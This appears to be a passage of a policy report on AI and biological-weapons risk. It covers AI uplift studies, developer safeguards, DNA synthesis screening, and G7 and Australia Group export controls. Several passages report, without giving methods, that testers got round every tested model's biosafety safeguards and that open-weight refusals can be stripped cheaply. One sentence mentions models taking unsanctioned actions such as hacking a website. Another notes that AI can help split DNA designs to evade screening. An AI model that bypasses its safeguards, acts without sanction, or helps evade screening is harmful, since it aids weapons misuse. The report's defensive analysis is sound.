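| Answering open-ended questions | Experts with PhDs, who scored 38% | The best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts |
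| Advising on experiments that go wrong | Experts, who scored 44% | The best models scored almost 90% higher |
| Writing a plan for a virology experiment | Non-experts with only the internet | Non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan |
| Designing a small ring of DNA from start to finish | None | Models still struggled |

Odds differ from probabilities, so if one in five of the internet group had written a feasible plan, 4.7 times the odds would mean that just over half of the AI group had. That is still a large effect, and much larger than any Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory, where a novice also has to keep cells alive and notice when something has gone wrong.

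AISI also reports that, in its own studies, novices using an AI model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more did better. It gives no success rates and describes no comparison group. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use of AI and success at growing cells, so this part of AISI's evidence is weaker than its test scores.

All these figures describe models released by October 2025, and several generations have come out since. In July 2026 the UK government promised that AISI would publish a second trends report within a year, with further biology tests. The findings AISI published that August concerned models that took unsanctioned actions such as hacking a website, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

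### Why the trial and the thresholds can both be right

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known types of weapon and a higher one for novel types. In its September 2026 system card, the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

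The first judgement does not necessarily contradict the trial, in which AI made no significant difference. Hong and colleagues tested models that were more than a year older, and they measured the average effect on beginners, whereas a developer has to worry about the most capable people who might misuse its model. Somebody with a few years of training knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, which many of the beginners could not do.

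Developers may also act on weaker evidence than researchers need to report an effect, adding safeguards because they cannot rule one out. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 5 to 7 per cent, a trial with 153 people would almost certainly miss the change. A company whose model anyone can use might still consider that increase large enough to justify a filter.

The two findings are therefore compatible, but the trial does not confirm Anthropic's judgement. The company writes its own thresholds, has reworded one of them, and decides when a model has reached them. Its verdict on Opus 5.5 is better evidence of its caution than of how much the model would help an attacker.

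On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he said the outcome he feared had not yet happened. MI5 had set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre that year, which draws on AISI's expertise. McCallum sees secret intelligence, so he is well placed to judge whether hostile groups are interested in these weapons. But his warning was a judgement, and he published no measurement that others could check.

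There is a little public evidence about actual use. In September Anthropic reported five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people had used Claude for biological work with potential weapons applications. It did not claim that any of these people meant harm. The count is small, but it includes only the cases that the company noticed and chose to report.

### Safeguards at the developer

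The UK's premise is therefore reasonable, but the size of the risk is uncertain, which favours controls that are cheap or also useful for other purposes. The Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) deals separately with prevention, detection, attribution (working out who was responsible), response and resilience. With several such layers, no single control has to stop everyone.

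The first layer is the developer's own tests and safeguards. AISI has found a way round the safeguards of every system it has tested, but this is getting harder for the best-defended models. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to defeat one system's protections against biological misuse, and over seven hours to defeat those of another system released six months later. A novice would probably take far longer.

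Simple, widely known tricks got past the safeguards on other recent models. A model's general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack, so safeguards depend on the company's effort and do not improve automatically as models become more capable. A government can press companies to do more by testing their models and publishing the results, although AISI still needs the companies' consent.

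This control largely fails for open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded one can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitoring. Developers could instead keep dangerous material out of the training data. AISI describes early evidence that this works without damaging useful abilities, but does not yet know how reliable the method is.

In December 2025 AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, safeguards on closed models mainly provide time to adapt before similar abilities become freely available, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". A few months is long enough to update the software that checks DNA orders, but seldom long enough to pass a law, so governments need most of their other defences ready beforehand.

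### Access to specialised biological models

Biological risk from AI comes both from chatbots and from models trained on genetic sequences, proteins and other biological data, which scientists use for tasks such as designing a new enzyme or drug. Universities and small companies produce many of these biological models, so a government cannot deal with them by talking only to five or six large developers.

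In February 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, found documented safeguards for only 3.2 per cent of 1,196 biological AI models, and documented risk assessments for only 2.5 per cent, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026). Most of the others are presumably of little use to an attacker, but without an assessment it is hard to know which ones could help.

Managed access allows only approved researchers to use a sensitive model, as with the trusted access promised to the AI Biosecurity Lab. In 2024, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University and his co-authors proposed that the US government review the most worrying biological models before release. The great majority would be exempt, which matters because biological models also help to develop vaccines.

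A government can also act earlier, on the data. The UK government has published guidance for organisations that hold large amounts of British genomic data, and will review whether to make it law. The Star reported that ministers were considering in August whether to intervene in partnerships between AI firms and academic institutions that hold large genetic datasets.

Managed access cannot work for a model whose weights are already public. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's count was adapted from an earlier one, so developers can turn a single open release into many other models. Managed access can still work for future models if their developers or funders agree to it before publication.

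### How synthesis screening works

Someone with a dangerous design on a computer still has to turn it into biological material. Usually the easiest way is to order DNA from a company that makes it. The company can check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to order, and it can compare the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If either check raises a concern, a specialist examines the order, and the company may ask questions, refuse, or tell the authorities.

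Nucleic acid screening began in the industry. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed how the technology could be misused. By the mid-2000s private organisations had developed screening software for sellers to use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

Open-weight models can make this control less reliable, but they do not defeat it, because they can supply a design but not the DNA. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* explains that comparing a sequence with known threats works less well when AI has redesigned it but kept its harmful function. AI can also help split a design into parts that each look harmless. Screening software therefore has to improve along with the models.

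Google DeepMind has developed SynthID Bio, which watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* calls it a proof of concept. A watermark could help a seller trace a design to the model that produced it. But someone trying to avoid detection can choose a model that adds no watermark, so a seller could infer very little from a missing one.

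### When one country's sellers do not screen

Suppose a British company refuses an order and reports the customer. The customer then places the same order with a company in a country with no screening rules, which sends a small tube by post. A customs officer cannot tell what sequence it contains. The British company has lost a sale and delayed the customer by perhaps a few weeks.

Conversely, while screening is voluntary in the UK, a customer whom an American seller has turned away can look for a British seller that does not screen. A national screening law therefore protects other countries as well as the one that passes it. It also prevents sellers that screen from losing domestic business to those that do not, as Franz, Hovde and Weathers argue in *Competitive Compliance* (2026).

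Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, create another gap. A laboratory that owns one no longer has to order DNA from a seller. The machine itself has to carry out the check, so governments have to regulate manufacturers too.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes targets for 2030. More than 80 per cent of companies that supply synthetic DNA or benchtop machines would screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get their material cheaply and easily.

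Even with coverage of 80 per cent, an attacker needs only one of the remaining companies. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want governments and suppliers to avoid revealing which companies might let an order through. An attacker who had to guess would probably choose a company that screens, and might be reported. However, this secrecy would also make it harder for the public to see which companies were careless.

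### The UK's guidance and its plans for a law

British screening policy is voluntary. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* dates from October 2024 and covers the laboratories that buy DNA and the companies that sell it. A government spokesperson told Bloomberg that the UK was the second country in the world to publish such guidance.

Some related duties are already law. The Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 lists dangerous pathogens and toxins, and laboratories must comply with the Act when they handle synthetic material related to these, according to a survey by RAND Europe and DSIT, then the science and technology department. But the guidance on checking customers and orders is not legally binding.

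Ministers have become more worried since they issued the guidance. In a policy paper explaining it, the UK government wrote that wider access to synthetic DNA might bring "a small increase in biosecurity risk". By July 2026 it was describing the risks from AI, DNA synthesis and automated laboratories as "significant". It had surveyed buyers and sellers about how far they followed the guidance. In its last days, Starmer's government promised to decide within a year whether the guidance should become law.

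Burnham's ministers appear to have continued the work. In August, people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that one option was to amend existing laws to make suppliers verify that their customers were legitimate and report suspicious requests to the authorities. Burnham abolished the technology department, so another department will have to carry out the plans. In late October, EconoTimes still described the guidance as voluntary, with a legal requirement as an option.

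Screening appears to be worth its cost. Franz and colleagues cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on it. This is probably the cost–benefit study for the UK that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published in December 2025. Patrick Vallance, then a science minister, told Parliament that his officials had invited the centre to present the study, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026).

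The precise ratio of benefits to costs deserves some scepticism, because analysts have to assume how likely an attack is and how often screening would prevent one. The cost estimate is more useful because analysts can estimate what software and staff cost, and free screening software has reduced those costs. A screening law would be worth having even if the true benefit were much smaller than estimated.

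### The new American policy

The United States has gone further by attaching conditions to public money. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the Biden administration's version, which required researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy from suppliers that followed the screening rules. In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. They issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it will apply in full from October 2027.

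NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements. Researchers with federal funding may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA
- use a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
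- verify its customers and report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will test suppliers by posing as attackers, a much stronger check than a company's own assurance. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases.

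The main weakness is that the policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who receive no federal money. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA") (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries about buyers who split an order of short pieces among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Manufacturers are encouraged, but not required, to take back the many already in use. NIST has a lot to do in little time, and Drew Endy of Stanford is unsure that it will get the money.

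Congress could close the largest gap by extending screening beyond researchers with federal funding. Two bipartisan bills, one in each chamber, would do this, but they will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027. NTI wants the next Congress to enact a combined version early in its term. A law would also be harder for a later president to reverse than an executive policy.

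The bills have unusual support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make DNA signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest in a control that falls mainly on another industry. The DNA makers' support is more persuasive because they would have to do the screening, although the careful ones would also gain from a rule that binds their competitors.

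### The EU and the pull of the American market

The European Commission has included synthetic nucleic acid screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. The European Parliament and the member governments must agree before the proposal becomes law. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* found uneven practice among European suppliers and compared voluntary guidance, conditions on EU research money and public purchasing, and a compulsory EU-wide rule. The UK currently has voluntary guidance, while the United States has something close to the funding and purchasing conditions.

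British officials have discussed screening with the EU in a technical exchange. Shared rules would spare sellers duplicate work, and common lists of dangerous sequences would stop buyers from seeking out the country with the shortest list.

This alignment may not need a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules on market access could spread screening abroad through economic incentives. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to American universities would presumably have to meet NIST's standard, and might find it simpler to screen all its customers that way. Suppliers with no American customers would not have this incentive, and an attacker would look for one of them.

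The UK should make screening compulsory for every seller and manufacturer, with technical standards close enough to the American ones that a company can meet both. A British law would not stop someone ordering from a supplier abroad that doesn't screen, but it would remove Britain as a place to buy without screening and give the police a report when somebody tried.

### Detection and vaccines

Even good screening cannot block every route to a dangerous pathogen. Gronvall notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from a seller, and wants more spending on vaccines and on hospitals' readiness for a pandemic. Governments and health services control most of these defences. Someone with an open-weight model could not disable them, but might use it to design a pathogen against which existing tests or vaccines work poorly.

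The first task is to notice an outbreak. A standard test checks for a particular disease, so it may miss a pathogen that nobody expected. *Metagenomics* avoids this by reading all the genetic material in a sample. The UK government says 18 NHS sites are setting up metagenomic testing for severe respiratory illness, which takes an average of seven hours to give a diagnosis, compared with two or three days for standard tests. A separate system tests wastewater at 31 sites, but its targeted version checks for 12 priority pathogens and could miss a new one.

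AI can also help defenders. In the year to July 2026, a team at the University of Cambridge developed what the government calls the first vaccine designed entirely by AI. The team wants it to protect against whole families of viruses, including mutated strains. That would be valuable against an engineered virus, if the vaccine works in people. The 100 Days Mission aims to speed up vaccine development, which is also one of the first tasks of the Cabinet Office's AI Biosecurity Lab.

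These defences are expensive and start to work only after people have fallen ill. But they would also save lives in a natural pandemic, so a government can justify them without knowing how much AI has added to the risk.

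## Whether the G7 can coordinate controls on dual-use technology

A British law on DNA screening would do more good if other countries passed similar ones, and the same is true of most controls on dual-use technology. The G7 seems a natural place to arrange this. In Ottawa in August 2025, the G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group promised to coordinate export controls on technologies and research with possible military uses, "through multilateral export control regimes and robust national systems". The directors were therefore relying on the regimes, which are groups of exporting countries that draw up lists of what to control, and on national governments, which decide who may export the listed items.

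### How the Australia Group controls exports

The regime for biology is the Australia Group, an informal group of 42 states and the EU. It began in 1985, after a UN investigation into chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war showed that ingredients and equipment had come from Western countries. Its members extended their work to biological weapons in 1991, according to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025). Australia is the permanent chair. All seven G7 countries belong, as do India and South Korea, but China and Russia do not.

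The group maintains five common control lists. Two cover chemicals and chemical plants, and the other three cover human and animal pathogens and toxins, plant pathogens, and biological equipment with its related software and technology. When a member proposes a new entry, technical experts may discuss it first. Licensing officials from all the members then decide by consensus, so any member can block the entry. Between meetings, the group sometimes uses a silence procedure, in which a change takes effect unless a member objects by a deadline.

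Each member has to put a listed item into its own law and then decide on each application to export it, so listing alone does not block a sale. At its meeting in Paris in June 2026, the Australia Group (2026) repeated that members keep "sovereign control over their licensing and enforcement measures". Members do tell each other about refusals, and they have a "no undercut" policy, though this too is a political promise. Under that policy, if Germany blocks the sale of a fermenter to a suspicious buyer, a French company should not make the sale instead.

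The system suits machines fairly well. For example, the equipment list includes automated DNA synthesisers that can make a continuous stretch of more than 1,500 bases with an error rate below 5 per cent. Manufacturers can measure both the length and the error rate, and customs officers can inspect shipments.

### Why AI models fit the lists badly

An AI model has no equivalent of the 1,500 units. Officials could measure the computing power used to train it, but a small model trained on viral genomes may be more useful to an attacker than a much larger chatbot. They could also test what it can do, but governments have not agreed on the tests. Brockmann sees this as a general problem with new technologies, because the characteristics that might define a list entry are still changing quickly. Governments also hesitate to restrict a promising industry when buyers could get the same product elsewhere.

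A model's weights are also a file, which a developer can send abroad in minutes without going through customs. Export-control officials call this an intangible transfer. The group's lists already include some software for controlled equipment, but its controls do not apply to software and information in the public domain. If the group listed model weights, a company might need a licence to email them to a foreign customer, but probably would not need one to post them on a public website.

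The United States has already tried to control exports of model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which mainly restricted exports of advanced chips. It also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but it did not cover open-weight models. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May, days before companies had to comply with most of it. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, see this as part of a wider turn away from AI safety that year.

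Governments can also use *catch-all controls*, which cover items that are not on any list. The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that British exporters may need a licence for any item if there are concerns that the buyer will use it for weapons of mass destruction. The rule also covers software and some transfers within the UK. So a London company that suspected a customer of wanting its protein-design model for a weapon would have to apply for a licence. Brockmann finds that many governments prefer this approach to listing a new technology too early. Catch-all controls work well with managed access, because the developer knows its customers, but less well for open-weight models, because the publisher has no particular customer to suspect.

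The Australia Group has been discussing AI for at least two years. According to the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* (2025), members discussed AI, DNA synthesis and automation at their June 2024 meeting. In August 2025 The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* urged the group to give this work priority. In June 2026 members updated the control lists and discussed AI again, but they announced no control on AI models. On AI, their public statement records only that they "noted both its benefits and risks".

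It is not publicly known what the UK has asked the group to do about AI, because members keep their substantive discussions confidential. In its export-control report for 2025, the UK government says only that it participates actively and supports efforts to make the group more effective. In the same report, it says that the National Security Council agreed, after a long internal review of emerging technologies, that the existing British system was "agile and effective" at managing the risks. The UK is therefore unlikely to be pressing hard for a new kind of control list.

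Outside critics say the regimes are slow because they meet only once or twice a year, need consensus, and lack high-level political support. G7 leaders could help with political support. But Brockmann considers the Australia Group the most consistent of the regimes at agreeing changes to its lists, probably helped by Russia's absence.

### An agenda that changes with the chair

Political support is hard to sustain when the agenda changes every year. At the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, under Canada's presidency, the leaders' main AI projects were a "Grand Challenge" to help governments use AI faster and a roadmap to help smaller companies adopt it. Shamir and Khullar, who work at RAND Europe, found that the governance of the most advanced models was mostly absent from the discussions. Yet Anthropic had tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 only weeks before. Shamir and Khullar thought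 the leaders could easily have agreed to research dangerous capabilities together, share intelligence on AI-enabled attacks and work on common export controls.

Canada was only partly responsible for the change. The EU had withdrawn a proposed law on liability for AI, and the UK and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. A different chair might have put frontier risks on the agenda, but would have struggled to get the others to agree to much.

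*Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), lists national programmes that fund what the members agreed, including $174 million over three years for Canadian adoption schemes and over £1 billion for British research computing. Many of these programmes predate the summit, and none deals with weapons.

The G7's digital ministers partly returned to the subject at France's meeting on 29 May 2026. Their declaration (G7, 2026) set four priorities: secure AI, wider adoption, the sector's use of energy and other resources, and the protection of children online. Under the first, they recognised that malicious actors may misuse AI for "the development of chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". But they set no limits on models that could be misused in this way and assigned no official to watch for such misuse. The discussions they promised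 with the OECD and the testing network are meant to make AI risk assessment methods easier to compare, but also to promote innovation and adoption.

The ministers' largest agreement was a common set of principles for protecting children online, including from AI chatbots. The UK government also gave this the most attention. Its *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online* opens with child safety and discusses chemical and biological threats only near the end. Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* reports that the energy impact of AI was a sticking point with the United States, and that the final text covers only energy consumption. This suggests that a single member could also narrow an agreement on access to AI models.

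The ministers also promoted open AI models, which they see as a source of growth and scientific progress. Their "Vision on AI openness", excerpted on the G7 Research Group's website, ranks systems by how much the developer releases, with those that include all their training data at the top. Shared definitions would help anyone drafting a control, because a law that treats open models differently has to define them. But the ministers discussed openness and biological misuse in separate parts of the declaration, and did not consider what to do about an open model that gives real help with a pathogen.

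Little is known about American plans for the G7 in 2027. The ministers wrote only that they welcomed the US presidency, and the United States does not appear to have published an AI programme for it. Its entry for the Canadian list emphasised lighter regulation of AI infrastructure and "exporting the American AI tech stack", which suggests another year devoted mainly to adoption. An American chair may be more willing to discuss biological weapons as such, since Trump has promised to lead an effort to enforce the BTWC.

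### What the compliance scores measure

If the G7 did agree on a control, the next question would be whether its members kept their word. The G7 Research Group has published compliance reports every year since 1996. For Kananaskis, its analysts chose 20 of the leaders' 148 commitments and looked for public evidence of what each member had done by 1 June 2026. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The analysts average the scores and convert them to percentages:

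percentage = 50 × (average score + 1)

So the overall average for Kananaskis, +0.61, becomes 80 per cent. That is the lowest final score since at least 2021, according to the figures in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026). The table compares the Kananaskis score with the G7 Research Group's final scores for the Hiroshima summit.

| Member | Hiroshima, 2023 | Kananaskis, 2025 |
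|---|---|---|
| European Union | 98% | 95% |
| Canada | 98% | 93% |
| United Kingdom | 95% | 90% |
| Germany | 95% | 78% |
| Italy | 93% | 78% |
| France | 98% | 73% |
| United States | 98% | 73% |
| Japan | 93% | 65% |
| Average | 96% | 80% |

Only two of the 20 Kananaskis commitments were specifically about AI. One was to sustain investment in AI adoption by smaller companies, and the other to use AI in energy systems and supply chains. Both scored 88 per cent. The six digital commitments, which also covered quantum technology and digital divides, did not require any government to make AI safer. Their average score was 91 per cent, which matches the figure Kirton reported for Kananaskis.

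The G7 Research Group has no compliance score for non-proliferation in 2025 because its analysts did not choose a commitment on it to assess. For the Evian summit, the group has given marks of 60 per cent for non-proliferation and 72 per cent for the digital economy. These marks rate the goals that its analysts set for the summit and do not measure whether governments kept their promises.

The method has other weaknesses. A member that starts work on every commitment but completes none still scores 50 per cent. Governments get credit for things they would have done anyway, such as funding their own technology companies. The analysts are volunteers who rely on public information, so they could not score secret work by a bioweapons group. The commitments they assess change every year, so some of the fall in scores since 2023 may come from harder commitments.

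The individual scores are more useful than the average. Members got full marks for promoting investment in quantum technology and for strengthening their borders, which each could do alone. The lowest score, 31 per cent, was for a promise to develop a joint roadmap for the market in critical minerals, with minimum standards that all would accept. A promise to reach a "common understanding" of how states repress their critics abroad scored only 56 per cent. Two cases don't prove that members are worse at keeping joint promises, but a common export control on AI would be much more like the minerals roadmap than like a national investment programme.

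### Different laws and outside suppliers

G7 members also have different laws. The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for developers of powerful models. Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, is meant both to address risks and to make Japan the best country in the world for developing and using AI. Members' rules on DNA screening differ too.

Countries can apply the same export control without having the same domestic laws. In April 2024 the UK introduced controls on quantum and semiconductor technologies and advanced materials that several like-minded countries had also committed to adopt. The items included dilution refrigerators, which cool quantum computers. Each government acted under its own law, so none had to wait for every member of an international regime to agree. The G7 could use the same method for AI models with dangerous biological abilities.

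This method works best when the participating countries make most of the product. Only a few companies make advanced dilution refrigerators, but capable open-weight models also come from China. If all seven G7 countries required a licence to export a certain kind of biological model, a buyer refused by an American company could download a Chinese one, which might be a few months behind. The buyer would be delayed, and the company would lose the sale.

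A joint control could also strengthen opposition to export controls outside the G7. China has sponsored three UN resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology, and Brockmann reports that developing countries have used them to criticise the export-control regimes. A new rule written by seven rich countries would support the complaint that these groups keep useful technology from everyone else. British officials can also raise the subject with China through a working group on export controls with the Chinese commerce ministry. They went to Beijing for it in May 2025, though their published account of the visit does not mention AI.

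### What the Global Partnership has achieved

G7 coordination has produced better results where members pay for practical help and do not need a common rule. The main example is the Global Partnership (WMD), which used British money to build an online library of advice on export controls, at first only for its own members. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2023* records that the library became free to the public that year. The report adds that customs authorities in Latvia and Estonia were using it to develop screening systems against shipments to Iran and Russia, and that small technology firms in India were using it to understand their own country's rules. This is early feedback chosen by the government that paid for the library, but it identifies users, some outside the G7.

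The Partnership's members have also invested in new technology against weapons. The Wilton Park summary of the June 2025 workshop gives three examples:

- MATCH, a project that has shown how a shared digital ledger could simplify declarations of dual-use chemical shipments between countries
- BioTracker, an INTERPOL system that uses machine learning to give early warning of biological threats
- BioPrevail, which encourages companies to find ways of making high-security laboratories easier to sustain in poorer countries

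The workshop's participants wanted the Partnership to do more. They proposed a common method for assessing the risks of new technologies, regular reviews of upcoming technologies, and exercises based on how somebody might acquire a weapon in five or ten years. They also suggested that it publish problems for companies to solve, as a NATO innovation programme does, and that AI models be evaluated and monitored for their use in CBRN weapons. They noted that large AI companies build in safeguards, while small start-ups may not know that their products could be misused.

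This was one rapporteur's account of a discussion, and it does not commit any government. The Partnership does not appear to have published a risk-assessment method since. In June 2026 the Australia Group welcomed "deeper ties" with the Partnership. Closer ties could connect the people who fund projects with those who write the export control lists, but the group named only one area of cooperation, disinformation about weapons.

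The Partnership's projects succeed partly because one or two willing countries can pay for them while the others stay out. The same arrangement limits what the projects can do about AI. The Partnership can train licensing officers or fund better detection software, but it cannot require any developer to apply for a licence.

### From a G7 sentence to British law

Suppose the UK wanted to require a licence to export the weights of any AI model that can redesign dangerous viruses. It could start from the directors' sentence from Ottawa, but the control would then have to pass through six stages and could fail at any of them.

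1. **G7 agreement.** The directors would have to name the technology, since "potential military-use items" could mean almost anything. One member could object, or the next chair could drop the subject.
2. **A technical definition.** British officials would have to describe the models precisely enough for a company to know whether its own was covered. The proposal could stall here for years if experts disagreed about how to test for the ability.
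3. **Consensus in the Australia Group.** The seven G7 countries would need the agreement of 35 other states, any of which could refuse to protect its own biotechnology industry.
4. **National law.** British ministers would add the entry to the UK's control lists, normally without a new Act of Parliament. They could delay, or another member could, and the group has no means of punishing either.
5. **The licence.** The Department for Business and Trade would decide each case, with advice from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. It received almost 15,000 applications for standard individual export licences in 2025. But a small laboratory might not realise that sharing a file with a colleague in another country counts as an export, and so never apply.
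6. **Enforcement.** Inspectors check companies that hold certain licences, and customs officers look for goods that left without one. Neither is likely to notice a file transfer by a company that never applied.

Much can still go wrong at the last stage, as the UK's existing controls show. Inspectors carried out 383 compliance checks in 2025 and rated 24 per cent of the companies they checked for the first time as non-compliant, the lowest of four grades. Officials made 172 seizures and stopped another 77 exports of unlisted goods because of concerns about how they would be used. Four companies paid settlements totalling nearly £4.3 million. Nobody was convicted that year, although four criminal cases were awaiting trial. In 2022 a court fined a company £660, plus costs, for exporting a controlled chemical to Pakistan.

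The public-domain exemption would also have to change, or a university could publish the same weights on its website without a licence. Changing the exemption would be a much larger step, because it protects ordinary scientific publishing. Most governments would probably refuse to do that because of a danger they cannot yet measure.

The G7 could help most with defining what to control and with the negotiations in the Australia Group. Its members have several of the institutes that test frontier models, so they could agree on a test for dangerous biological abilities and jointly propose a control based on it to the group. If another state blocked the proposal, the seven could still put the control into their own laws, as the UK and its partners did with quantum technology in 2024. The control would cover closed models that companies in their own countries sell or share, but not open-weight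 models from China.
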